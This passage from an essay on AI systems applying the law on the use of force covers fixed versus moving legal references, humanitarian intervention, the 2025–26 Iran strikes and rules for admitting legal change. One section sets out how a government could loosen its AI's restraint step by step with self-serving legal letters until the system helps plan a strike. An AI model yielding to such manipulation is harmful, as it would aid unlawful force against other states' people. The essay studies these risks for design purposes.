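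A designer today cannot know what states will later outlaw, just as a designer in 1920 could not have known what they would outlaw eight years later. Cyber operations may be an example. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018), written by a committee of lawyers from many countries, describes an emerging view that a cyber operation can be a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one. Lawyers disagree about operations that do serious harm without physical damage, such as causing a major stock exchange to crash. If states later agreed that such an operation is a use of force, a system fixed to a narrower reading might still help with it.

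Failing to refuse an attack is different from ordering one. The new prohibition would still bind the government, and its officials could refuse to take part. But officials might mistake the system's cooperation for legal clearance, especially if it had refused unlawful orders before.

The table changes much less after 1945. Leaving aside the argument over the strikes on Iran, a system fixed to the law of 1945 would have given the answer most lawyers now consider right on three of the four acts. The law has plausibly loosened only on force against armed groups, and there a later reference date is not always better. The Charter does not specify who can commit an armed attack, so a system fixed to its text alone would have refused fewer uses of force than one fixed to a strict reading of the 1986 judgment. Four acts are a small sample, but they suggest that new permissions to use force have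 been rarer since 1945 than the argument against a fixed reference implies.

### Humanitarian intervention

Intervention to stop mass killing is the hardest case for a fixed reference, because a refusal may be legally correct and still lead to many deaths. The International Law Association's report defines humanitarian intervention as a state's use of force in another state, without that state's permission, to prevent or end a humanitarian catastrophe affecting people other than the intervening state's own citizens. The Security Council can make such an operation lawful by authorising it, so the dispute is about what states may do without its authorisation.

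Some writers argue that Article 2(4) does not ban a limited rescue operation, because such an operation is not "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of the other state. The International Law Association rejects this reading. The drafters added those words to reassure weaker states, and the records of the 1945 negotiations show that they wanted a ban without loopholes. A right of humanitarian intervention would therefore have to come from what states have done and accepted since.

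During the Cold War, India invaded East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979. Each invasion stopped a government that was killing large numbers of people. But the invaders relied mainly on self-defence, so they did not propose a new right for others to accept, and other states condemned each invasion as a violation of the ban on force.

The record from the early 1990s is more favourable to humanitarian intervention. In 1990 the Economic Community of West African States sent troops into Liberia's civil war to end massive atrocities. Other governments did not condemn the operation as a breach of the ban on the use of force, and the President of the Security Council later commended the group's efforts in two statements. In 1991 Britain, the United States and others set up safe havens in northern Iraq. Johnston quotes a British Foreign Office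 lawyer who told a parliamentary committee in 1992 that the intervening states had acted under the customary "principle of humanitarian intervention". The United States relied on a Security Council resolution instead, so the two main participants disagreed on the legal basis.

Both sides still argue about Kosovo. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. The UN Security Council had not authorised the campaign, and Russia or China would probably have vetoed a request. Britain told the Council that the bombing was an exceptional measure to prevent "an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". When Yugoslavia sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice, Belgium argued that such an intervention does not violate Article 2(4). No other NATO government explicitly claimed a right of humanitarian intervention.

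Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing and lost by twelve votes to three. The vote is weak evidence for a new right, because five of the twelve were NATO members, and a government can decline to condemn a war without accepting that it was legal. In September 1999 the Group of 77, then more than 130 developing countries, rejected "the so-called right of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the Charter or international law. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Intervention in Kosovo*, an editorial written soon after the bombing, describes a dilemma between the ban on force and the goal of stopping grave violations of human rights. An independent commission of inquiry later called the intervention illegal but legitimate.

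States then had a chance to recognise the right in writing. In 2001 an international commission proposed the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states must act if a government will not protect its people from mass atrocities. At the 2005 World Summit, heads of state and government said they were prepared to take collective action "through the Security Council" against genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They did not endorse a right to act without the Council. The International Law Association also found no support for such a right in the General Assembly's debates that April.

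Britain has kept to its position. In August 2013, after a chemical weapons attack in Syria, the government published three conditions for humanitarian intervention. There must be convincing evidence of extreme and large-scale distress, there must be no practicable alternative to force, and the force used must be necessary, proportionate and strictly limited to relieving the distress. Denmark published a broadly similar opinion. Britain relied on the doctrine again in April 2018, when it joined American and French air strikes in Syria.

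Watkin (2020) quotes a critical opinion by the international lawyer Dapo Akande, who described Britain as "one of only a handful of States" that accept a right of humanitarian intervention. Akande thought the British view would require "a radical restructuring" of the most fundamental rules of the international legal order. Johnston also quotes a brief that Britain and the Netherlands filed in an American human rights case in 2012. The two governments warned that good motives do not excuse a government from the basic requirements of international law, and that proving a new rule takes painstaking analysis of state practice and opinio juris. By that standard, Britain's own evidence for a right of humanitarian intervention is thin.

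Most writers agree that intervention without consent or Security Council authorisation is unlawful. A minority consider it lawful, and others place it in a legal grey area if it meets strict conditions. Because of these disagreements, the International Law Association finds it difficult to call the practice "unquestionably unlawful". The designer of an AI system therefore has to decide how sure the system must be that an action is unlawful before it refuses to help. Under the same reference law, a system told to refuse anything probably unlawful would have declined to help plan the bombing of Yugoslavia, while one told to refuse only clear breaches might have helped.

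On the majority view, a refusal based on the law of any date since 1945 would have been legally correct. Because the law did not change, Kosovo is a better example of an unlawful act that many people believe was right than of a legitimate legal change that a restraint would have blocked.

### Breaking the law to improve it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2009), in *Reforming the international law of humanitarian intervention*, calls Kosovo the most recent in a series of illegal interventions with plausible moral justifications. Reform is a separate question, since a state might break the law to save lives without wanting to change it. In *From Nuremburg to Kosovo*, Buchanan asks when a state may act illegally in order to make the legal system morally better. The title refers to the trials after the Second World War, where the victors convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war, although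 it was doubtful that individuals could be guilty of this crime under international law when the war began.

Buchanan considers it inadequate to reply, as many do, that anyone who breaks the law for this reason cannot be sincerely committed to the rule of law or is imposing personal moral views without authority. He argues that the answer depends on a complex set of factors. He is right that the reply is inadequate, because people can be committed to a legal system without thinking that every rule in it is good, and international law has no legislature that reformers can petition.

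The problem of who decides is more serious. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia removed the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people, but it also installed a government friendly to Vietnam. Other states had to judge Vietnam's motives from outside, and a right to invade broad enough to cover that case could cover many worse ones. Governments that use force usually believe in their cause, or at least say they do.

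An illegal act meant to reform the law can also fail to change it. If NATO had bombed Yugoslavia to establish a right of humanitarian intervention, the Group of 77's reaction and the 2005 summit text would count as a defeat. The lives it saved could still justify the bombing. But defending an illegal act as a way to improve the law requires some prospect that other states will accept the change, and a government about to start a war is badly placed to judge that.

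Buchanan's approach is even harder to apply to an AI system, which would have to weigh the moral factors itself or accept its government's assessment of them. Designers tie AI systems to law largely to keep them from making such moral judgments, and relying on the government's assessment would let it remove the restraint whenever it claimed a good cause. A designer could agree with Buchanan about states and still want the machine to refuse to commit an illegal act, leaving people to do it and answer for it.

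### Other ways to change the law

States can sometimes change the law on force without breaking it. They tightened it by treaty in 1928 and 1945, and in principle they could loosen it the same way. In practice this is difficult, because the UN Charter prevails over conflicting agreements, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it. Buchanan proposes that states authorise humanitarian interventions by treaty, but such a treaty would conflict with the Charter.

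A treaty can more easily record a state's consent to intervention on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether the Union would also need the Security Council's approval, but its members have agreed to the principle in advance, which Yugoslavia never did.

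The UN Charter can in principle be amended, but Article 108 requires a two-thirds majority, which is now 129 of 193 states. All five permanent members of the Security Council would also have to ratify the amendment, and a right to intervene without the Council would weaken their veto.

The Council can also authorise a particular operation without changing the general rule. In 2011 it authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. The Charter already gave the Council this power, so a system fixed to the Charter of 1945 could have recognised the decision if its designer had let it accept new facts and the Council's judgment of them. But since 1990 the Council has treated atrocities inside a single country as threats to international peace, and a system using a narrower 1945 understanding of such threats might have treated the authorisation as beyond the Council's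 powers.

Governments can also make legal claims without acting on them. In 2013, Britain published its legal position on Syria on the same day that Parliament voted against military action. Neither that statement nor the fourteen years of argument after the bombing of Yugoslavia established a right of humanitarian intervention. The example suggests that an AI system's refusal would not have greatly reduced Britain's influence over the law.

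People can also act without the AI system, as NATO's planners did in 1999. This answer will weaken as armed forces rely more on AI for intelligence, logistics and targeting. Acting without it could then mean a slower operation, more civilian deaths, or no operation at all. The answer also counts against the restraint, because a government that can easily intervene lawfully without its AI system can also invade another country unlawfully without it.

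The best objection is that a state normally breaks no law by declining a lawful use of force, since self-defence is a right it may choose not to use. If the system wrongly refuses to help, the state loses an option, whereas wrongly helping may lead the state to commit aggression. Even duties that seem to require action leave room for refusal. NATO's founding treaty lets each member decide what action it considers necessary when an ally is attacked. The International Court of Justice has held that states must stay within the limits of international law when they act to prevent genocide.

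When the law is unclear, there is good reason to prefer a wrongful refusal to wrongful help, but refusals can still do harm. A state facing an invasion could lose territory or lives because its AI system applied an outdated definition of armed attack. Apart from such cases, the argument against a fixed reference does not fully support its conclusion. A restraint makes it harder to create a new permission by using force first, but that is only one way to change the law, and it has not been very successful since 1945.

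### When refusals count as state practice

The argument is stronger if AI systems' refusals can affect customary law. Suppose many governments use systems tied to an old rule, and those systems refuse thousands of requests. If each refusal counts as an act of the state, the record will show widespread compliance with the old rule. Lawyers may then cite that record as evidence that the rule has not changed.

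For this to happen, an AI agent's conduct would first have to count as the conduct of its government. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that it can, based on the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. These articles attribute to a state the acts of its organs and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The government gives its agents their goals, supplies their computing power, and can shut them down while they are working. On this view, agents can act for the state without becoming legal persons.

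The Commission's commentary poses an obstacle because it requires an act of state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* reads this loosely, on the ground that people deploy, configure and prompt the agents. This reading suits an agent that carries out an order better than one that refuses it, since the official who gave the order wanted the opposite result. The 2001 articles hold a state responsible even when an organ acting in its official capacity disobeys instructions. But that rule protects those whom the state has wronged, and it does not imply that the state accepts the organ's view of the law.

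If states did treat agents' decisions as practice, the amount of evidence would be enormous. *Treaty-Following AI* expects tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions per agent per year, all recorded and open to verification. The catalogue that Lewis and colleagues compiled has just over 400 self-defence reports covering 73 years. *Treaty-Following AI* presents the volume as an advantage, because a large, authenticated record of agents complying with a treaty could stabilise its interpretation and make it harder for anyone to distort the law by planting false documents. It also suggests that a treaty could direct agents to look mainly to one another's practice, so that their interpretations converge.

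The proposal concerns treaties that states would write for AI agents, so applying it to refusals under the law on force is a further inference. The stability that helps a new treaty could make an old customary rule harder to change. If thirty governments used systems fixed to a strict reading of the 1986 judgment, the systems would refuse to plan strikes against armed groups that no state has sent, even if diplomats from some of those governments claimed that such strikes were lawful. If the refusals count as state practice, those states' practice would be inconsistent with their claims, and other governments might give the claims less weight. A designer who later consulted the record might then build the old rule into the next system as well.

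The thirty governments might not have decided independently. Kolt expects AI agents used in legal work to depend on a small number of models, whose assumptions would pass to every agent built on them. A single developer's reading of the 1986 judgment could therefore look like the settled practice of states on several continents. Counting it as such would defeat the purpose of requiring state practice to be representative.

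Opinio juris, the belief that the law requires a practice, is a larger difficulty. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that states had a duty not to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas, and pointed out that they rarely did so. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, replied that this would prove a custom only if states abstained because they felt legally obliged to. If a government decides against a strike because it is too expensive, too risky or unpopular, its restraint is not evidence of a legal rule.

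An AI system built to apply the 1986 judgment can write down a legal reason each time it refuses, but it will give that reason whether or not its government agrees with the judgment. The written reason therefore doesn't make the refusal better evidence of the government's view of the law. *Treaty-Following AI* accepts that treating AI agents' interpretations as a state's opinio juris "may be far more contested" than treating their actions as its practice.

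The government's decision to install the restraint is a more sensible place to look for its legal view than the refusals themselves. Ministers express a legal view if they announce that they installed the restraint because international law forbids these strikes, but not if they wanted to avoid accidents or the developer offered no other version. In either case there is one government decision to assess, however many refusals follow. Most of the refusals would probably be secret, and conduct that other states do not know about can hardly contribute to custom. A government that still worried about hardening the old rule could declare publicly that its systems' refusals do not express its legal opinion.

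Wrongly helping a government affects the law more directly than wrongly refusing to help. When a system with an outdated reference helps with something that states have since prohibited, the government carries out the act, officials give the orders, and ministers usually defend it as lawful. The questions of whether a machine's conduct belongs to the state and whether a machine can hold a legal opinion therefore don't arise. As a result, omitting a new prohibition from the reference could weaken the current law more than omitting a new permission could preserve the old law.

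## How a moving restraint lets a state loosen its own limits

An AI system with a moving reference would learn of new prohibitions that a fixed reference leaves out. It would also learn of new permissions, and the government that wants a permission usually publishes most of the legal argument for it. In the invented case of the nuclear site, the deploying state could loosen its own restraint like this:

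1. The government decides to destroy the site.
2. Its lawyers cannot show that an attack is about to happen, so they write an opinion in which "imminent" also covers a threat that would be harder to deal with later.
3. The government publishes this reading as its legal position, for example in a letter to the Security Council.
4. The AI system, which has instructions to follow current law, finds the letter and treats it as evidence of what the law now is.
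5. The system helps plan the strike. The government later cites the strike, and the lack of protest, in support of the next one.

Every document the system relies on is genuine, but people could still interrupt the sequence. The lawyers could refuse to sign the opinion. Other governments could object to the published letter, though states often send such letters only after the bombing has begun. The designer has the most control at the fourth step, when deciding how much weight the system gives its own government's statements. After that, the restraint depends on officials being willing to reject a plan the system has approved.

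The last two steps are an inference, since no one has documented an AI system taking them. The first three do not require AI, and American statements about Iran between June 2025 and April 2026 show what they can look like.

### How "imminent" can widen

Arguments about striking first usually begin with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote to the British that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming", leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

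D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, describes two current readings of imminence. Under the temporal reading, an attack is imminent when it is already on its way. Under the contextual reading, it is imminent when the state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to prevent it. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), by Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton on the website Just Security, attributes the contextual reading to Israel, Britain and Australia.

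The contextual reading of "imminent" is attractive because it lets a state defend itself while it still can. If a state knows that its enemy will attack on Friday and that it cannot prevent the attack after Tuesday, making it wait until Friday would leave it with little more than a right to retaliate. But this reading still assumes that an attack is coming. A lawyer who asks only whether the chance to destroy a dangerous capability is about to pass has dropped that assumption and moved from anticipatory to preventive self-defence, while still using the word "imminent".

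### Osirak and the American letters

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The United States joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a former US government lawyer, quotes the American position that there was no evidence that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack", and that the military capacity to destroy another state was not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. In the Council, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrower reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

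According to the same writer, no American government had ever adopted preventive self-defence as a legal theory. Even the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested instead on the claim that Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

On 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel began bombing Iran, the United States struck three Iranian nuclear facilities. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) reported the strikes to the Council and gave their aim as destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stopping it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. It also said that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures, which answers Kirkpatrick's objection to the Osirak raid but not the objection about capacity.

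On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. The US Mission to the United Nations gave the American justification in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). The fullest official defence came on 21 April, when the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, issued *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

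| American statement | Imminence | Continuing conflict | Collective self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981, on Osirak | Capacity is not enough without evidence of an attack or a plan for one | No part of the quoted position | Not at issue, since the United States was judging another state's raid |
| Letter of June 2025 | The word does not appear; the nuclear threat is to be judged in light of more than four decades of Iranian conduct | Israel's campaign is the latest stage of a conflict between Israel and Iran | The main ground, in defence of Israel |
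| Letter of March 2026 | Any analysis of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct | American operations are the latest stage of a conflict already reported in June 2025 | A further ground, after the defence of the United States itself |
| Statement of April 2026 | The United States does not rely on it | The main ground; the conflict has continued since at least June 2025 | Still claimed, at Israel's request |

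When Israel bombed Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981, the United States asked whether Iraq had been planning an attack. By April 2026 the United States no longer claimed to need an imminent attack to justify force, because on its account the fighting had never stopped. The same argument was available in 1981, since Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and never signed an armistice, but the Security Council still condemned the raid.

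Each American statement also relies on earlier ones. The March letter cites the June letter to show that the conflict exists, and the State Department cites both, along with ten letters sent between 2021 and 2024. An AI system that counted documents would find about a dozen supporting the claim, all from one government.

The April statement also stretches an older American position. In 2016 an earlier legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that a state lawfully fighting a particular armed group did not have to reassess whether an attack was imminent before every action. The State Department applies this to a war between states, and adds that the state need not reassess necessity and proportionality either. The former government lawyer's second article, *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026), points out that Egan's sentence covered neither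 extension. A 2016 American policy framework had said that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when that force could affect other states' rights.

As ThePrint reported, the department posted the April statement on its website but did not send it to the media or post it on its official social media channels. A foreign ministry could easily have missed it, but software monitoring government websites would have found it the same day.

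### The argument over the strikes

The defenders mainly argue that the armed attack required by Article 51 had already happened. The State Department counts well over 100 attacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied groups on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. Iran also fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024. Kenneth Watkin, who helped draft the Virginia-Georgetown manual, argues in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) that a ceasefire pauses a conflict without ending it, and that the hostilities since 2019 never formally ended. He attributes the armed groups' attacks to Iran because of its "substantial involvement" with them, the test from the Nicaragua judgment. JINSA, an American security think tank, adds that the right of self-defence lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to continue.

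Other defenders rely on imminence. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli legal institute, argues that Iran had reached a "breakout capacity of zero", meaning it could quickly produce material for a bomb, and that a threat becomes imminent when the last technical chance to stop it is about to pass. It also argues that many small attacks can add up to one armed attack. The State Department does not rely on imminence, but it also says in a footnote that a state's last effective chance to defend its people from a nuclear attack may come before the enemy has the weapon, and that such programmes are often secret. Webster's test came from a dispute over a steamboat, whereas a state that waits too long to deal with a nuclear weapon may not get another chance to defend itself.

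Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen do not think the 2026 strikes met the legal requirements, but they take the security problem seriously. In *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026), they argue that the Security Council failed to act against a government that had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and that Israel then could not lawfully respond until an attack was imminent.

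The critics answer that an existing armed conflict determines whether humanitarian law applies, not whether a new attack is lawful. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make the 2022 invasion lawful. The threshold for an international armed conflict is also very low, because capturing a single soldier can start one. The Trump administration had itself announced that the June 2025 war was over. Just Security quotes the president declaring its "Official END" and notes that in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended.

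The evidence of an imminent attack was also thin. Shortly before the war, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Iran was "not enriching right now", and in March the director of the National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. On necessity, Just Security reports that Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. DAWN (2026), a human rights organisation, argued that strikes preceded by weeks of military build-up and three rounds of diplomacy could not meet the *Caroline* test. In a letter included in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* collection, more than 100 international law experts stated that the strikes violated the Charter.

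The critics' March article in Just Security says that Iran had made no prior armed attack on Israel, which is hard to reconcile with Iran's missile barrages of 2024. The April article addresses the barrages better by noting that both followed Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials in Damascus.

The critics have the stronger case on the 2026 war, though, partly because writers sympathetic to Israel concede much of it. Shany and Cohen regarded Israel's June 2025 operation as part of its defence against an ongoing attack, but still thought the later ceasefires and the damage to Iran's nuclear programme made the new operation harder to justify. Watkin expects the view that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a conflict to attract the most support, and says the American case is most open to challenge on that point because the government's reasons were unclear and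 kept changing. The June 2025 strikes are a closer question, and experts disagreed about them at the time.

### Protests, votes and silence

Iran replied to the first American letter within three days. In its *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Iran's Mission to the United Nations, 2025), Iran denied having attacked either country and called the American view of Article 51 a "self-serving misinterpretation". It cited the Osirak resolution and argued that slogans and old grievances have no bearing on whether force is lawful. Iran overstated its case in claiming that the International Court of Justice has consistently ruled out force against future threats, because in 1986 the Court expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. But the letter clearly rejected the American view, and Iran had already sent ten other letters that month. Iran protested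 again in 2026, and its foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), cited the Osirak resolution again in April.

The reactions of third states were harder to interpret. According to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, condemned both the American and Israeli strikes and Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) collects statements from the first day. In a joint statement, Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, but they did not say whether the strikes were legal. Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but their statements quoted in the collection do not adopt its legal argument. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later called the operation "inconsistent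 with international law", even though his government had supported it.

Shany and Cohen record several similar responses. Belgium's foreign minister said the operation did not comply with legal norms but was justified for global security. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought that a legal classification would achieve little and that this was no time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy rejected the operation's legality, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both sides. In 2024 the Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of 120 countries, had already objected to the wide reading, reaffirming that self-defence applies only after an armed attack has occurred, according to Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* (2026).

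The Security Council voted twice on 11 March. Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, reports that thirteen members voted for a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states, while China and Russia abstained. China's ambassador said the text did not reflect the root cause of the conflict. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, and AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador calling it a "blatant misuse" of the Council. A Russian draft then urged all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, and failed with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. Latvia voted against it, saying that it agreed with the draft's principles but that Russia was violating them every day.

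Neither vote was on whether the strikes on Iran were lawful. So the thirteen votes cannot count as acceptance of the American claim, and the failure of the Russian draft does not show that states had lost interest in the ban on force.

The war's active phase lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. A naval blockade of Iranian ports and a memorandum of understanding followed. Sedehi (2026), in *Active, Articulated Silence*, examined more than ten statements about the war that the European Union made up to July. In them, the EU condemned Iran's attacks but never mentioned the United States or Israel. Sedehi argues that this selective silence may amount to recognising the results of the strikes as lawful, which would breach the duty not to recognise situations created by serious violations of peremptory norms. But Sedehi expressly does not argue that the silence changes the law on force.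 An AI system that found the article would need to distinguish those two claims.

### What three systems would have concluded in March 2026

Suppose that in mid-March, after the second letter and the two votes, someone had asked an American AI system to help plan further strikes on Iran.

With a reference fixed at the end of 2005, the system would probably have refused. The law it applied would have included the Osirak resolution and the requirement of an armed attack, and no accepted right of preventive self-defence. But the American argument depended heavily on factual claims, and a fixed reference cannot protect a system from claims that are false or incomplete. If the system had accepted its government's account that an Iranian attack was still under way, it could have helped with the strikes under the law of 1945.

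A moving reference that counted all states should also have led to a refusal. The Non-Aligned Movement had reaffirmed the narrower rule, several governments had called the war unlawful, and few had endorsed the American legal claim. But a system that scored governments by the tone of their statements could have listed Canada and Australia as accepting the claim. If it had also treated silence as consent, ignoring the conditions for acquiescence, it might have concluded that most states accepted the claim.

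A system that deferred to its own government would have helped it, because the government had told the Council that it was acting in self-defence and the system would have had no reason to check. A Spanish system built the same way would have refused, and an Iranian one would presumably have treated Iran's missile attacks on its neighbours as self-defence. All three would have been following "current international law" as their own governments interpreted it. The OpenAI contract left similar room for the government's interpretation, since the department's own lawyers would apply its references to the law.

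The war began on 28 February and the letter followed on 10 March. A system asked to help with the first strikes could therefore have consulted only the June 2025 letter and any unpublished advice the government gave it. In March it would have received a broader account of imminence, and in April an official statement that imminence was unnecessary. The limits on its help would have loosened twice in two months without any change to its instructions.

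### Best readings and defensible readings

A lawyer asked what a rule means looks for the best reading, the one most strongly supported by the text, the precedents and the views of other states, while a lawyer defending a client needs only a defensible reading that a competent colleague would be willing to sign. Both jobs are respectable, but advice written to defend a client is a poor guide to what the law requires. The former official writing in Just Security wants government lawyers to treat the law as "a standard to be met", even when their colleagues are pressing for a particular outcome.

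An AI designer has to choose between having the system follow the best reading of the law and having it accept any reading that is likely enough to be correct. This choice can matter more than the reference date. Suppose a system estimates that its government's reading of "imminent" has a 20% chance of being correct. With the same documents and the same estimate, the system refuses if it follows the best reading but helps if it accepts any reading with at least a 15% chance.

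A moving reference can also raise the system's estimate for a legal reading. Official letters, articles by former officials and sympathetic think tank papers all make the reading look more respectable, even when they repeat one another. A reading that the system put at 10% one year could pass the 15% threshold the next, largely because of what its own government and that government's supporters had written.

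*Treaty-Following AI* lists the exploitation of loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements between states on AI, whether a state orders its agents to do it or the agents do it unprompted. A state would be tempted because it wants the other side's agents to follow the best reading of the treaty and its own agents to have some room for manoeuvre. A government values that room most in a crisis, when it badly wants to act, and in the law on force a court will seldom penalise it for a poor legal argument.

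Letting a system act on a defensible reading of the law is sometimes legitimate. A government under attack may have to act before its lawyers can settle a disputed point, and a system that insisted on near certainty would refuse lawful requests. But a designer who accepts that argument should openly set the level of legal certainty required in particular situations. Telling the system to accept its government's legal position hides that threshold and lets the government choose it each time.

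### Does one state's claim matter?

A well-built moving reference would be less exposed to this danger. One state cannot change custom by itself, and a system that applied the International Law Commission's tests properly would give an American letter no more authority than a Spanish one. If it also had an accurate record and gave silence no more weight than the law allows, it would have refused in March 2026.

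The law changes when enough states accept a claim, but a system's reference law changes when the system concludes that they have, even if it is wrong. In March 2026 states had not accepted the American claim, but a badly designed system could have concluded within a minute that they had. It would then have stopped refusing to help with the strikes, even though they were no more lawful than before.

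The deploying state has several ways to influence that conclusion. It may maintain the document store, choose the model and supply the intelligence reports. It also decides which mistakes to correct. Officials will complain if the system wrongly refuses to help with a strike, and engineers will investigate. If it wrongly agrees, the officials have what they wanted, and the error may go unnoticed. Over several years of updates, even an honest government could end up with a more permissive system than anyone had planned.

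A mistake in the reference can also affect the law, though less directly, because strikes carried out with the system's help become part of state practice. The former official writing in Just Security expects other states to see the Iran war as a precedent that erodes the ban on force.

### Self-serving claims and legitimate first moves

Refusing every claim that benefits the state making it would be too strict. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the seabed off its coasts, which plainly benefited it. Other coastal states made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty recognised the right for all of them.

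Dannenbaum and Hamilton describe how a state could make a principled attempt to change customary international law by breaking a rule. It would propose a rule that applies to every state, set out a doctrine that others could use, seek support from the Security Council, the General Assembly or a regional organisation, and keep its operation within narrow limits. They conclude that the United States and Israel did none of this over Iran. Shany and Cohen read the same conduct more generously. They note that both governments defended themselves in legal terms, which they take to suggest that states challenging the current order may want to revise the law rather than abandon it.

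The most revealing of these tests is whether a state would let others use its rule. If the conflict of June 2025 never ended, as the American theory holds, then Iran was still in it too, and could arguably have bombed American bases in January 2026 without waiting for a new attack. The United States would reply that only the victim of the original aggression has a right of self-defence, and that Iran was the original aggressor. Iran says the United States was. If the rule depends on each side's own account of who started a 47-year quarrel, it permits both to strike first.

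A government can also be tested against its past positions. Changing its mind does not prove bad faith, since the law could never change if states always kept to their old views. But neither American letter mentions Osirak or explains why the 1981 reasoning no longer holds. If the United States had told the Council that its old position was wrong, and that any state may destroy a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme, other governments would have had a clear proposal to accept or reject.

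These tests can still mislead. A cynical government could publish a general doctrine, ask for a Council vote it expects to lose, and then do what it had always intended. A sincere one might fail them because an emergency left no time for diplomacy. Britain's doctrine of humanitarian intervention does fairly well on them because it is public, general and narrowly drawn, yet most states reject it. At best, the tests show whether a state is seriously proposing a rule, not whether other states have accepted it.

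When a state openly claims a new permission to strike first, an AI system deciding whether to help does not have to judge the state's motives. The permission does not exist until other states accept it, so the system can refuse sincere and cynical reformers for the same reason. Some sincere reformers will then have to act without its help.

The case is harder when a government says the existing law already permits the strike, as the United States said about Iran. Because nobody admits to changing the law, the system cannot wait for other states to respond to the change. It has to decide whether the government's account of the existing law is the best reading or only a defensible one.

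## Rules for admitting legal change

An admission rule is a test that a claimed change in the law must pass before an AI system starts to apply it. A system with a fixed reference admits no changes, while one that defers to its own government admits whatever the government's lawyers write. Several designs lie between these extremes. Only one, a treaty written for AI agents, comes from the literature on AI. The others adapt rules that lawyers made for courts, treaties and custom, and applying them to AI systems is an inference.

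### Refusing only manifest violations

A designer can avoid most updates by having the system refuse only clear breaches of the law. The model for this is Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Under it, a leader commits the crime of aggression only if the state's act "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the UN Charter.

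The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2008) records a disagreement over the word "manifest" two years before states adopted the definition of the crime. Supporters wanted the word to keep minor and "grey area" cases out of court, partly so that as many governments as possible would accept the definition. Opponents replied that every act of aggression is a manifest violation and that the wording was too ambiguous. Others thought the clause would add little because the Statute already limited the Court to grave crimes.

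The boundary in an AI system would move without any formal update. If states came to agree that a disputed type of force was unlawful, the system would begin to refuse it. If a serious dispute arose, the system would stop refusing, and the system itself would decide whether the dispute was serious.

The main danger of limiting an AI system's refusals to clear cases of aggression is that it would refuse very little. *Crime of Aggression*, a critique of the ICC definition, names only two leaders who would clearly have met the threshold: Adolf Hitler for invading Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein for invading Kuwait in 1990. Even in the Polish case, a system that relied on the German government's account would have found a plausible claim of self-defence, because Germany staged an attack on one of its own radio stations and blamed Poland.

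In the invented case of the nuclear site, the system might well help. When states adopted the ICC definition in 2010, they agreed that none of character, gravity or scale could by itself make a violation manifest, and one night's bombing of one site is small in scale. The government could also create a grey area by publishing a legal opinion and waiting for sympathetic articles. The test should therefore be whether other states seriously dispute the point, regardless of what the government's own lawyers write.

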